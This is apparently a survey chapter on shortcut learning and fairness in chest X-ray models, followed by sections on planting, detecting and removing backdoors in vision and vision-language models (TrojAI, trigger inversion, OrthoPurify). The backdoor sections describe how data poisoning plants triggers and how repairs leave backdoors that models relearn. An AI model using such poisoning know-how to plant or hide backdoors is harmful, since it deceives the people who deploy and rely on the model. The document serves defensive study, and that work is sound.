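Hiding the metal token would not have solved the problem. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans, and most regions of an NIH scan were enough to identify its source. The network could also tell scans from Mount Sinai's wards apart from those from its emergency department, which used X-ray machines from different manufacturers.

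Early COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut, because developers often took all their positive scans from one source and all their negative scans from another. Anything that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive scans, many cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative scans from the NIH. The model lost half of its predictive performance on scans from Spain.

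Attribution maps showed that the model used the lungs but also the image edges and the laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues then trained an image generator to make negative scans look positive and vice versa. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also the markers and borders.

To check whether the detector used the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative scan. The detector's odds of COVID-19 for the negative scan rose about a million-fold. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches the same size, only four raised the odds more. This is good evidence that the marker could change a diagnosis, but one pair of scans cannot show how often it did.

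A test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in patient positioning in their American and Spanish data, so some of the performance that carried over to new hospitals may also have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

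### Race in an X-ray

Removing race is more difficult than removing a marker, which requires no decision about what counts as medical evidence. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believed was impossible to see in a scan. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

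The researchers could not find a simple explanation for how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Race remained predictable after the researchers removed bone-density information, and one-ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole, so an engineer has no obvious region to mask.

The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and transferred poorly between institutions. The ultrasound predictions seemed to depend on known differences between patient groups, such as those that appear when researchers divide a large population by race.

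### How Yang and colleagues tested the corrections

If a diagnostic model uses race, sex or age as a shortcut, it may make more errors for some groups than for others. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training methods could prevent this and whether the benefit lasted at other hospitals. The study used six public chest X-ray collections with about 854,000 images in total, from Boston, Stanford, two sources in Bethesda, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam. It also checked some findings on skin and eye photographs.

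The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston data alone, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, twelve settings per method and three random starts. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any finding. The groupings were by age, sex, race, and sex and race together.

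One of the six methods was ordinary training, and another averaged the network's weights over the course of training. Two gave more influence to groups that were rare or badly served. The remaining two used an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the patient's group from the embedding. The feature extractor learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda L_{\text{group}}$$

where the two terms are the errors in predicting the disease and the group, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The minus sign rewards the extractor for making the adversary fail.

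All of these are training methods, and none involved finding a race feature in a finished network and disabling it. The researchers analyzed the models' internals afterwards to measure how much demographic information each one encoded. They froze each model's feature extractor, trained a linear probe to predict the patient's group from the embedding, and used the probe's AUC as the measure.

The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For "no finding", that error is calling a sick patient healthy, and for the three diseases it is missing the disease. The groups compared include Black and white patients, and people aged 18 to 40 and 80 to 100.

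### Fairness in Boston and elsewhere

Ordinary training left large gaps, up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed-lung task.

The corrections worked well on new scans from the original hospital. In the enlarged-heart task, ordinary models had a gap of 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, and the best corrected models nearly eliminated it with a similar overall AUC. But in the "no finding" task, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well the predicted risk matches the share of patients who have the condition. A doctor who reads the model's output as a probability could be misled more about one group than another.

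Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston models on the other five collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over predictably. Across 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing the fairest Boston model would have worked very well. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the same choice would tend to make fairness worse elsewhere. Only Stanford's collection, among the five, recorded race, so the results on racial fairness depend on a single new location.

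The reason a gap can reopen is simple arithmetic. If $G$ is the gap between two groups and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in their error rates after the move, then

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

A correction at the original hospital changes $G_{\text{old}}$ but may not change the other terms. In one example, an ordinary model trained at Stanford wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The model had passed its fairness test at Stanford without any correction, and it would have passed again if retested there.

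### Choosing a model by its embedding

A developer usually has to pick a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice. They first discarded models that were too much less accurate on the original data than the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to choose from the rest and measured how much the chosen model's gap exceeded the smallest available gap, averaged over 42 combinations of outside collection, task and patient grouping.

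Choosing the model whose embedding contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, one of the two adversarial methods did best on average. These findings overlap because adversarial training is designed to remove group information from embeddings.

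The evidence for the rule is weaker than its p-value of about $10^{-93}$ suggests. A rank test on 42 combinations could not produce a number that small, so the test must have compared the study's 1,000 random resamplings of the data. More resamplings would have made the p-value smaller without making the benefit larger. The advantage is probably real for these collections, but the p-value does not measure how many patients it would help.

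Yang and colleagues did not establish why the rule works. One possibility is that some models equalise errors in Boston by using group information to cancel another bias, and the cancellation fails where the patients or the machines are different. A model with little group information is less able to do this. The probe located nothing to edit, but it was useful because it ranked finished models by a property that the usual fairness test did not measure.

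### Encoding an attribute and relying on it

The correlation between encoding and unfairness does not show that one causes the other. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed that a successful probe proves little, because almost any network passes on some of the information about race that an X-ray contains. On the Stanford data, a probe on a disease model's embeddings identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. A probe on a network trained only on everyday photographs also scored 0.78, and a probe on a network with random weights scored 0.67.

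Part of the measured unfairness can also come from the test set. Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. At Stanford, the model's rate of wrongly giving "no finding" for Black patients fell from 23% to 20%, matching the rate for the other groups. But the model still found fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients than in white patients (72% against 78%). When Yang and colleagues balanced their test data in a similar way, some gaps shrank while others remained significant.

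*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's encoding of age causes unfairness. The researchers trained 125 versions of a research model to detect fluid around the lungs, with training signals that strengthened or weakened its information about age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, the versions with more age information should be less fair. The effect was weak in the original data, with a rank correlation of 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers altered the training data so that patients with the condition were on average 11 years older than the rest, and it disappeared when they balanced the ages.

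How strongly a model encoded age was, on its own, a poor guide to its fairness. Among versions that could predict age about equally well, the disparity was 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the altered data. Brown and colleagues also found a race shortcut in models that detect an enlarged heart, and some fairer versions of those models were just as accurate. But in a skin model that was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, changing the age information made no consistent difference to fairness, so deleting it would have been the wrong repair.

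Some demographic information is medically useful. Breast cancer is more common in women, and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored these facts could make worse diagnoses. Yang and colleagues suggest that when an attribute actually affects a disease, a model should rely on it only as much as the true effect justifies. This is much harder to achieve than eliminating all reliance on the attribute, because the effect may differ between places and change over time.

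### Subtracting race from a finished model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an edit in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They kept the weights of public image models fixed and removed 24 patient characteristics, one at a time, from the embeddings of 230,697 Boston X-rays. After each removal, they refitted the head and measured how much worse it became at detecting ten findings. The table gives the results for three characteristics, averaged over six models.

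| Characteristic removed | AUC of a probe before removal | Loss of AUC in detecting findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the three characteristics, sex was the easiest to read from the embedding but mattered least to the findings. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the hospital's own records predicted the loss better than probe scores did, explaining about half of the variation. An engineer who used probe scores to decide what to delete would have started with sex, which would not have helped.

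Kim and colleagues measured the racial gap as the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four racial groups. Removing race only reduced the gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, which are associated with race in these data, widened it to 0.079 because the head lost useful evidence about the heart.

This is weaker evidence against editing than it looks. The method subtracts the part of the embedding that a patient's recorded race predicts, so everyone in a racial group shifts by the same amount. A fixed head that adds up weighted features would still rank the patients within each group in the same order, so the AUC gap could change only because the researchers refitted the head. Yang and colleagues' gaps depend on a decision threshold, and shifting a whole group's scores could change those gaps considerably. The projection other researchers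 used on band-aids is also a different operation, since it removes all variation along a direction, including differences between patients of the same race.

Some of the gap that the edit failed to close may have been noise. The gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, so it is always positive, and chance differences in small groups make it larger. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

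The subtraction also left much of the information in place. A nonlinear probe could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, much as gender remained detectable in face embeddings after linear removal. Yang and colleagues got their best results from training that discouraged the whole feature extractor from encoding the group. That is a far more extensive change than deleting one direction from a finished model, so their success is not evidence that such a deletion would achieve the same results.

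Kim and colleagues measured gaps differently from Yang and colleagues and relied mainly on one hospital, so their study is not a replication of Yang and colleagues' main result. A limited check on Stanford data again found that removing race barely reduced accuracy and that a racial gap persisted. A convincing test of an edit would compare error rates before and after the edit at several new hospitals, at the threshold each hospital would use.

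### What a hospital can conclude about a product

Radiology products face the same change of setting. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, cites a count of 691 AI and machine-learning medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration by late 2023, most of them for radiology. Across the studies it covers, models lost up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly identify as healthy, when tested at outside sites. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients they detect, usually stayed above 85%. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether a correction for bias still worked at the new site.

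According to Yang and colleagues, the regulator did not require testing on outside data and relied on the maker's own assessment. A maker could truthfully report that its corrected model treats groups equally, and a hospital with different machines and patients could still find a gap between groups. Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep measuring accuracy for each group after a model goes into use. This requires confirmed diagnoses for enough patients in each group, which a small hospital may take years to collect.

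## Removing backdoors from vision models

A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody plants on purpose, unlike the hospital shortcuts in chest X-ray models, which arose by accident. It has no effect until an image contains a particular trigger. The fullest evidence on finding and removing backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA wanted to protect organisations that buy or download models they did not train, but its testers built the test models themselves, so these count as research models. The other studies in this section planted backdoors in research models or in public ones, and none tested a production system.

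### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that tie a trigger to a wrong label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a version in which the trigger is an ordinary feature, such as a person wearing glasses. The attacker changes the labels of some pictures that show this feature and leaves the pictures themselves unaltered.

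Suppose a face recognition system opens the doors of an office. An attacker adds photographs of various people in red-framed glasses to its training data, all labelled as the office manager. The network learns to recognise faces, because most of the data is labelled correctly, but it also learns to identify anyone in red frames as the manager, so a stranger wearing them can walk in.

An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because nobody in the test photographs wears red glasses frames. Measuring worst-group accuracy doesn't help either, because a buyer doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one, and so can't define the group to test.

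Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), using images whose correct label differs from the attacker's:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label}}{\text{all images with the trigger}}$$

If the system mistakes 190 of 200 strangers in red-framed glasses for the manager, the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%. Its accuracy on everyone else could still be 98%, the same as before the attack. Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate the ASR, so researchers measure it on backdoors they planted themselves.

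Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers in the wild. TrojAI's detectors had been run on models from public repositories and had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors often failed on types of models they were not designed for.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model on any images. An engineer collects models known to be clean and others known to contain backdoors, then computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as the maximum, average and spread. A classifier learns which combinations of statistics indicate a backdoor. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the engineer has to either use statistics that don't depend on it or sort the weights first.

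This method is fast and works best on small models. Reese and colleagues explain that a network working near its full capacity has little room for a backdoor, so the changes the backdoor makes stand out. In a large network with spare capacity, those changes are spread thinly and look like ordinary variation.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the label. For each label $t$, a program searches for a small patch that makes the model give that label to almost any clean image $x$. In a common form, it looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

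$$\sum_x \text{loss}\big((1-m)\,x + m\,p,\; t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The mask is 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 where the image is unchanged. The first term is small when the model predicts $t$, and the second keeps the patch small. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, the patch might have to cover a quarter of the sign to produce any given label. If one label needs only 2%, the program has probably found something close to a planted trigger. Unlike weight analysis, this method gives the engineer a picture to inspect.

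The search is slow. If a trigger affects only one kind of sign, the program has to test pairs of labels, and 100 labels make 9,900 pairs. One TrojAI team cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by focusing on whichever label looked most promising. For models that locate several objects, existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, when TrojAI's limit was ten minutes. A scanner designed for the task took a few hundred seconds.

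A small patch can also change the label in a clean model when two classes look alike. To filter out such false alarms, the same team identified the smallest set of neurons whose activations distinguish the two classes, and the set through which the patch changes the label. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch reproduces a natural difference between the classes. This check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

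### The TrojAI tests

The US standards institute NIST ran TrojAI's evaluations. The testers trained 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In most rounds they published one set of models for developing detectors and kept two sets secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran them on the first secret set using machines cut off from the internet, so the teams could not examine the hidden models by hand. Teams could still gradually tune a detector to that set through repeated submissions, so NIST used the second secret set to check for this.

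In the early image-classification rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes. Each trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or a colour filter over the whole picture. A model could have up to four triggers. Some worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour.

A badly trained model also makes consistent mistakes, and attackers can design patches that fool even a clean network. To avoid confusing these problems with backdoors, the testers made their models as accurate and as resistant to such patches as they reasonably could. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme.

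The table shows three teams' results with trigger inversion. The AUC measures how well a detector's suspicion scores separate backdoored models from clean ones.

| Image-classification round | Published models | Models in the first secret set | AUC, best team | AUC, other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88, 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91, 0.65 |
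| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.86 | – |

These scores would be less useful to a buyer than they look, because backdoors are probably much rarer among downloaded models than in TrojAI's tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 10 models in 10,000 have a backdoor, it will flag 9 of them and 999 clean models, so fewer than 1% of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

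The detectors also transferred poorly. NIST ran the detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on the models from all three. The task was the same each time, so this should have been an easy distribution shift. One team's February detectors did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, but the team had already worked on both. Success on a later round would be better evidence that a detector can handle a new attack, and none of the leading teams' detectors did well on a round later than their own.

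Transferring methods to another domain was even harder. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that teams needed extensive work to adapt their methods. The programme shows that researchers can build a good detector for a known family of models, but it does not show that a buyer can use the same detector on any model.

### Natural trojans

Some of the false alarms may have reflected real weaknesses. In nine of TrojAI's first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Reese and colleagues call a weakness a "natural trojan" when a model acquires it by itself, by learning a shortcut such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them in most pictures. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger. For example, they could exploit CLIP's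 weakness to written words by putting an "iPod" label on a household object.

To see how serious such weaknesses were, the testers searched for patches that would fool the models from the September 2022 round, focusing on patches with the size and position of TrojAI's triggers. In backdoored models, some of these patches reproduced the planted trigger, so the testers excluded them. None of the remaining patches fooled a model more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable to the remaining patches.

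Natural weaknesses of this kind therefore exist but are less reliable than planted ones. The result covers only small patches on a sign, so it provides little evidence about a shortcut such as a grassy background, which fills much of the picture.

The testers also found that, in some rounds, the wrongly flagged clean models had received more of the training meant to make models resistant to misleading patches. The testers had used that training to make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart, but it may have made some clean models harder to identify. They did not establish that it caused the false alarms.

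It hardly matters to someone maintaining a model whether an attacker planted a trigger or the model learned it by accident from the data. Trigger inversion searches for inputs that change the model's answer, whatever their origin, so it could also help find ordinary shortcuts that are small enough to fit in a patch.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

The TrojAI report has a chapter on whether interpretability tools can reveal a backdoor. The experiments with sparse autoencoders and probes used language models, so they are indirect evidence about vision models.

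The researchers took two question-answering models, a clean one and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully", and trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of their 12 layers. If one of the features represented the backdoor, the trigger should change the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but similar differences appeared when the researchers compared harmless inputs, including some with the control word "talkative". They therefore could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor, though with only one model of each kind, they could not rule it out.

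Linear probes did much better. The researchers trained a probe at each layer of 40 language models, some with several backdoors, to recognise when a backdoor was active. The median AUC of the best probe for each backdoor was 0.993. For almost all backdoors, performance levelled off after the fourth layer, so the signal was already present early in the network.

However, the probes were trained on examples that contained the trigger. A defender who has such examples already knows what the trigger is, so these probes cannot discover an unknown one. They could still help an engineer decide which layer to repair after trigger inversion has found a likely trigger.

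### Pruning and fine-tuning

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) divides most recent repairs into those that prune neurons and those that reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are dormant on clean images, because they may respond only to the backdoor's trigger. It then trains the rest of the network on clean images to recover lost accuracy. As with Linhardt and colleagues' pruning, removing dormant neurons risks losing some that have a legitimate but rare use. Adversarial neuron pruning instead removes sensitive neurons, where a small change to the weights is enough to bring out the backdoor's behaviour.

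In the second family, an engineer pastes the reconstructed trigger onto clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them. For the office door, these would be photographs of many people in red frames, each labelled with the person's real name. This directly penalises the network for using the frames. Fine-tuning on clean photographs alone does not, because they contain no red frames. Karim and colleagues report that clean fine-tuning fails against strong backdoors.

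According to Karim and colleagues, searching for sensitive neurons or triggers takes a lot of computation. Pruning methods also need a cut-off for deciding which neurons to remove, and a cut-off that suits one dataset or attack may not suit another. Adversarial neuron pruning loses accuracy when the engineer has too few clean images.

### How TrojAI scored repairs

A repair can lower the ASR by ruining the model, so TrojAI combined attack success and accuracy in a score called fidelity:

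$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 90%. It has removed 0.80 of the ASR and kept 0.95 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is the product, about 0.75. For a clean model, the first fraction counts as 1, so only the loss of accuracy matters. TrojAI also tested repair methods on clean models, because a buyer often won't know whether a model needs repairing.

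The June 2024 image-repair round had only 24 hidden models. The table compares a simple form of weight pruning with two versions of a method from the research institute SRI.

| Repair | ASR after repair | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

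Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in a table, but the other figures in that row are consistent with 0.94. Pruning did the most damage to clean models. A buyer who pruned a model as a precaution could end up with a classifier that was wrong half the time.

SRI's method adds a second network that compares the activations from a new image with those from 300 clean reference images. This network then either rejects the image or rewrites its activations so that the model gives the right answer. The backdoor remains in the original model, so anyone who copied that model without the second network would still have it.

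The method also relied on training material that a buyer may lack. SRI trained the second network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with example images that contained the triggers. In a separate test, using reference images from a different domain raised the ASR from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy from about 97% to 90%. Many edits do worse under distribution shift, but the triggers still came from the same programme.

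Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is still an unsolved problem. Repairs reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

### Repaired models that relearn the backdoor

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a repair can mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the model still has it but no longer shows it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, using research models that classify small photographs. They repaired backdoored models with five leading methods, all of which achieved a very low ASR, and then measured how easily the models relearned the old behaviour.

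All the repaired models relearned the backdoor quickly. The attack success rate recovered by about 82 percentage points on average in models repaired with adversarial neuron pruning, and by about 85 in those repaired with one fine-tuning method. Models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one under the same conditions, so the repaired models must have kept something of the original attack, which a standard test right after the repair would have missed.

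Models that the researchers repaired using the true trigger stayed clean. This repair is impractical because the defender must know exactly what the attacker did, but it shows that durable removal is possible. One of the five methods that failed used a reconstructed trigger, so a rough reconstruction may be enough to suppress a backdoor but not to eliminate it. Accurate diagnosis therefore has a benefit that the ASR does not measure.

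Min and colleagues attribute the relapses to how little the repairs changed the models. The failed repairs left the weights close to those of the backdoored model, while the repair that used the true trigger moved them further away. Their own defence, designed to increase this distance, gave more lasting protection.

### Projecting out changes to the weights

A newer method, OrthoPurify, tries to remove the part of the weights that stores the backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests it mainly on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, two public models that take pictures and text and answer in text. The researchers planted the backdoors in the adapter, a small component that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. People often fine-tune only the adapter for a new task.

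The method compares the suspect model with its public original. Fine-tuning changed a layer's weight matrix from $W_0$ in the original to $W$ in the suspect model, a difference of $\Delta W = W - W_0$. A standard decomposition breaks $\Delta W$ into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The defender then briefly fine-tunes the original on a few clean examples and decomposes the resulting change in the same way.

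In LLaVA, most of the main directions in a backdoored adapter were within 30° of those from clean training. One was usually more than 70° away. OrthoPurify treats any direction beyond 50° as part of the backdoor and projects it out of the change. For a single direction $d$ of length one, the repaired layer turns its input $x$ into

$$W_0\,x + \Delta W\,\big(x - (d\cdot x)\,d\big)$$

This edit resembles projecting a concept direction out of a network's activations, but it should do less damage to the network's other behavior because the original weights $W_0$ still process the whole input, including the part along $d$. It removes only the change that fine-tuning made to how the layer processes that part.

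The main tests covered six attacks on each model in two tasks, captioning pictures and answering questions about them. OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, attack and task, using 64 clean examples. The table shows LLaVA's captioning results for three of the attacks.

| Repair | ASR, small patch | ASR, faint overlay on the whole image | ASR, slight warping |
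|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.4% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 0.6% | 86.9% | 52.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 74.2% | 86.0% | 81.6% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-pruning almost eliminated the patch backdoor but left the overlay backdoor mostly working, so a test with only one kind of trigger can be misleading. The researchers adapted the older methods from image classifiers, which may have put those methods at some disadvantage.

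OrthoPurify usually preserved the quality of the models' ordinary answers, and sometimes improved it. The largest loss on the question-answering task was about 9 points, in LLaVA. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to a backdoor in the image encoder, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%. The method also worked against an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to hide the telltale direction, although the defender had to lower the threshold from 50° to 20°.

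The method requires the original weights to be available and clean. If an attacker had poisoned the original, the backdoor would already be in $W_0$, and the comparison would not reveal it. TrojAI's testers trained models from scratch whenever they could, which leaves a defender with no original for comparison. Reese and colleagues note that fine-tuned models made detection much easier, so OrthoPurify's perfect scores come from a more favourable setting than TrojAI's image rounds.

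Yang and colleagues argue that their repair, OrthoPurify, goes deeper than earlier ones. They measured how much of the weight change along the suspicious directions remained after each repair, as a share of its original squared size. The older methods left at least 93% of it or increased it, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. That is a good reason to expect a more durable repair, but the main tests measured attack success only immediately afterwards, so they do not show whether the remaining change would let a model relearn its backdoor as quickly as the models Min and colleagues tested.

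## Whether explanations find the fault and whether edits based on them beat other fixes

In Min and colleagues' tests, backdoors returned after repairs that did not use the attacker's true trigger, but not after one that did. Someone fixing an ordinary shortcut also needs to identify the fault correctly. Several studies have examined whether explanations help people do this, and a 2026 comparison tested whether the resulting repairs work better than methods that don't use the network's internals.

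### How engineers use explanations

Explanations mostly served engineers in the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied. About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model performed badly and hoped explanations would help.

One organisation was developing models to detect drivers' facial expressions from video. Its model for raised cheeks relied on the mouth instead, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Attribution maps helped the engineers spot such problems in small sets of videos, but the organisation had 100 million frames, and averaging the maps over them produced nothing meaningful. It considered grouping similar maps, much as SpRAy does, but people would still have had to work out what each group meant. None of the interviewees had deployed a method that explains a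 model's behaviour as a whole.

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 companies and public organisations. They asked each whether a hypothetical room classifier for blind people was ready for use. The classifier was trained on professional-looking photographs from the web, but its users would take ordinary pictures at home. Only two practitioners worried about such natural differences, for example darker images. Attribution maps were almost the only explanations anyone mentioned, and nobody used the debugging tools that researchers had published.

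Some practitioners did not look for shortcuts if the model was accurate enough. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." This is risky because a shortcut raises accuracy on test images that contain the same shortcut. Most practitioners tested their suspicions by changing the data or model and retraining. Only three described a direct check, such as masking part of an image to see whether the model's answer changed.

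Practitioners found more faults when they had better tools and a reason to look. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 18 people each spent an hour with a research model that recognised ten bird species. An interactive tool showed them attribution maps, written summaries of the features the model used, and an expert's notes on each species. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, but some test pictures did not, so the model made visible errors.

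Two-thirds of the participants identified faults. The average score was 3.5. Participants earned a full point for a fault only if they also suggested a suitable correction. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it does not show how much the explanations helped.

The participants mostly missed faults that caused no errors. For example, the model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, but the test pictures had water too, so it still classified them correctly. Participants seldom looked for such problems unless the researchers prompted them, although some came across one while investigating something else. Some also assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified picture was a legitimate feature, which would lead them to accept any shortcut that gave the right answer.

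### Shortcuts that users did not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on research models with known shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the images of one class, they added a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or blurred the background. They then measured how strongly each trained model relied on the planted signal:

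$$\text{score} = P(\text{model picks the planted class with the signal} \mid \text{it picked another class without it})$$

The researchers counted a model as faulty if it had a score above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class. They compared explanations from the two kinds of model, using concept directions, four types of attribution map, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

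Attribution maps and concept directions could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew which signal to look for and used images that contained it. Both methods were less effective for the blur. Attribution maps also gave false positives, sometimes highlighting the planted signal in models that did not rely on it.

On images without the signal, none of the methods reliably distinguished the faulty models from the sound ones. That matters because an engineer who has never thought about hospital tags has no reason to select the images that contain them.

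The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They saw attribution maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts.

None of the explanations helped unwarned people detect the shortcut. For people who had been warned, only concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible. Professional engineers might have done better, as the practitioners in the bird study did. But those practitioners could start from visible errors and search for features by name, and they too overlooked shortcuts that caused no errors.

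The negative result from Adebayo and colleagues applies to the most common explanation tools, but not to every kind. They did not test methods that cluster attribution maps or generate counterfactual images. Counterfactuals have since exposed at least one previously unreported shortcut, the rail tracks in pictures of freight cars.

### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender compared three explanation-based repairs with two standard alternatives, using research models trained from scratch on five image collections. Four collections each had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. Each rare group, in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth collection, 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural mix. The task there was to identify a follicle's stage of growth, and the shortcut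 was the follicle's size.

The alternatives correct a model without explaining it:

- **Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups on which it has been making larger errors. This stops the network from doing well on average while neglecting a small group.
- **Deep feature reweighting**, or DFR, retrains only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the network has already learned the real feature but gives it too little weight.

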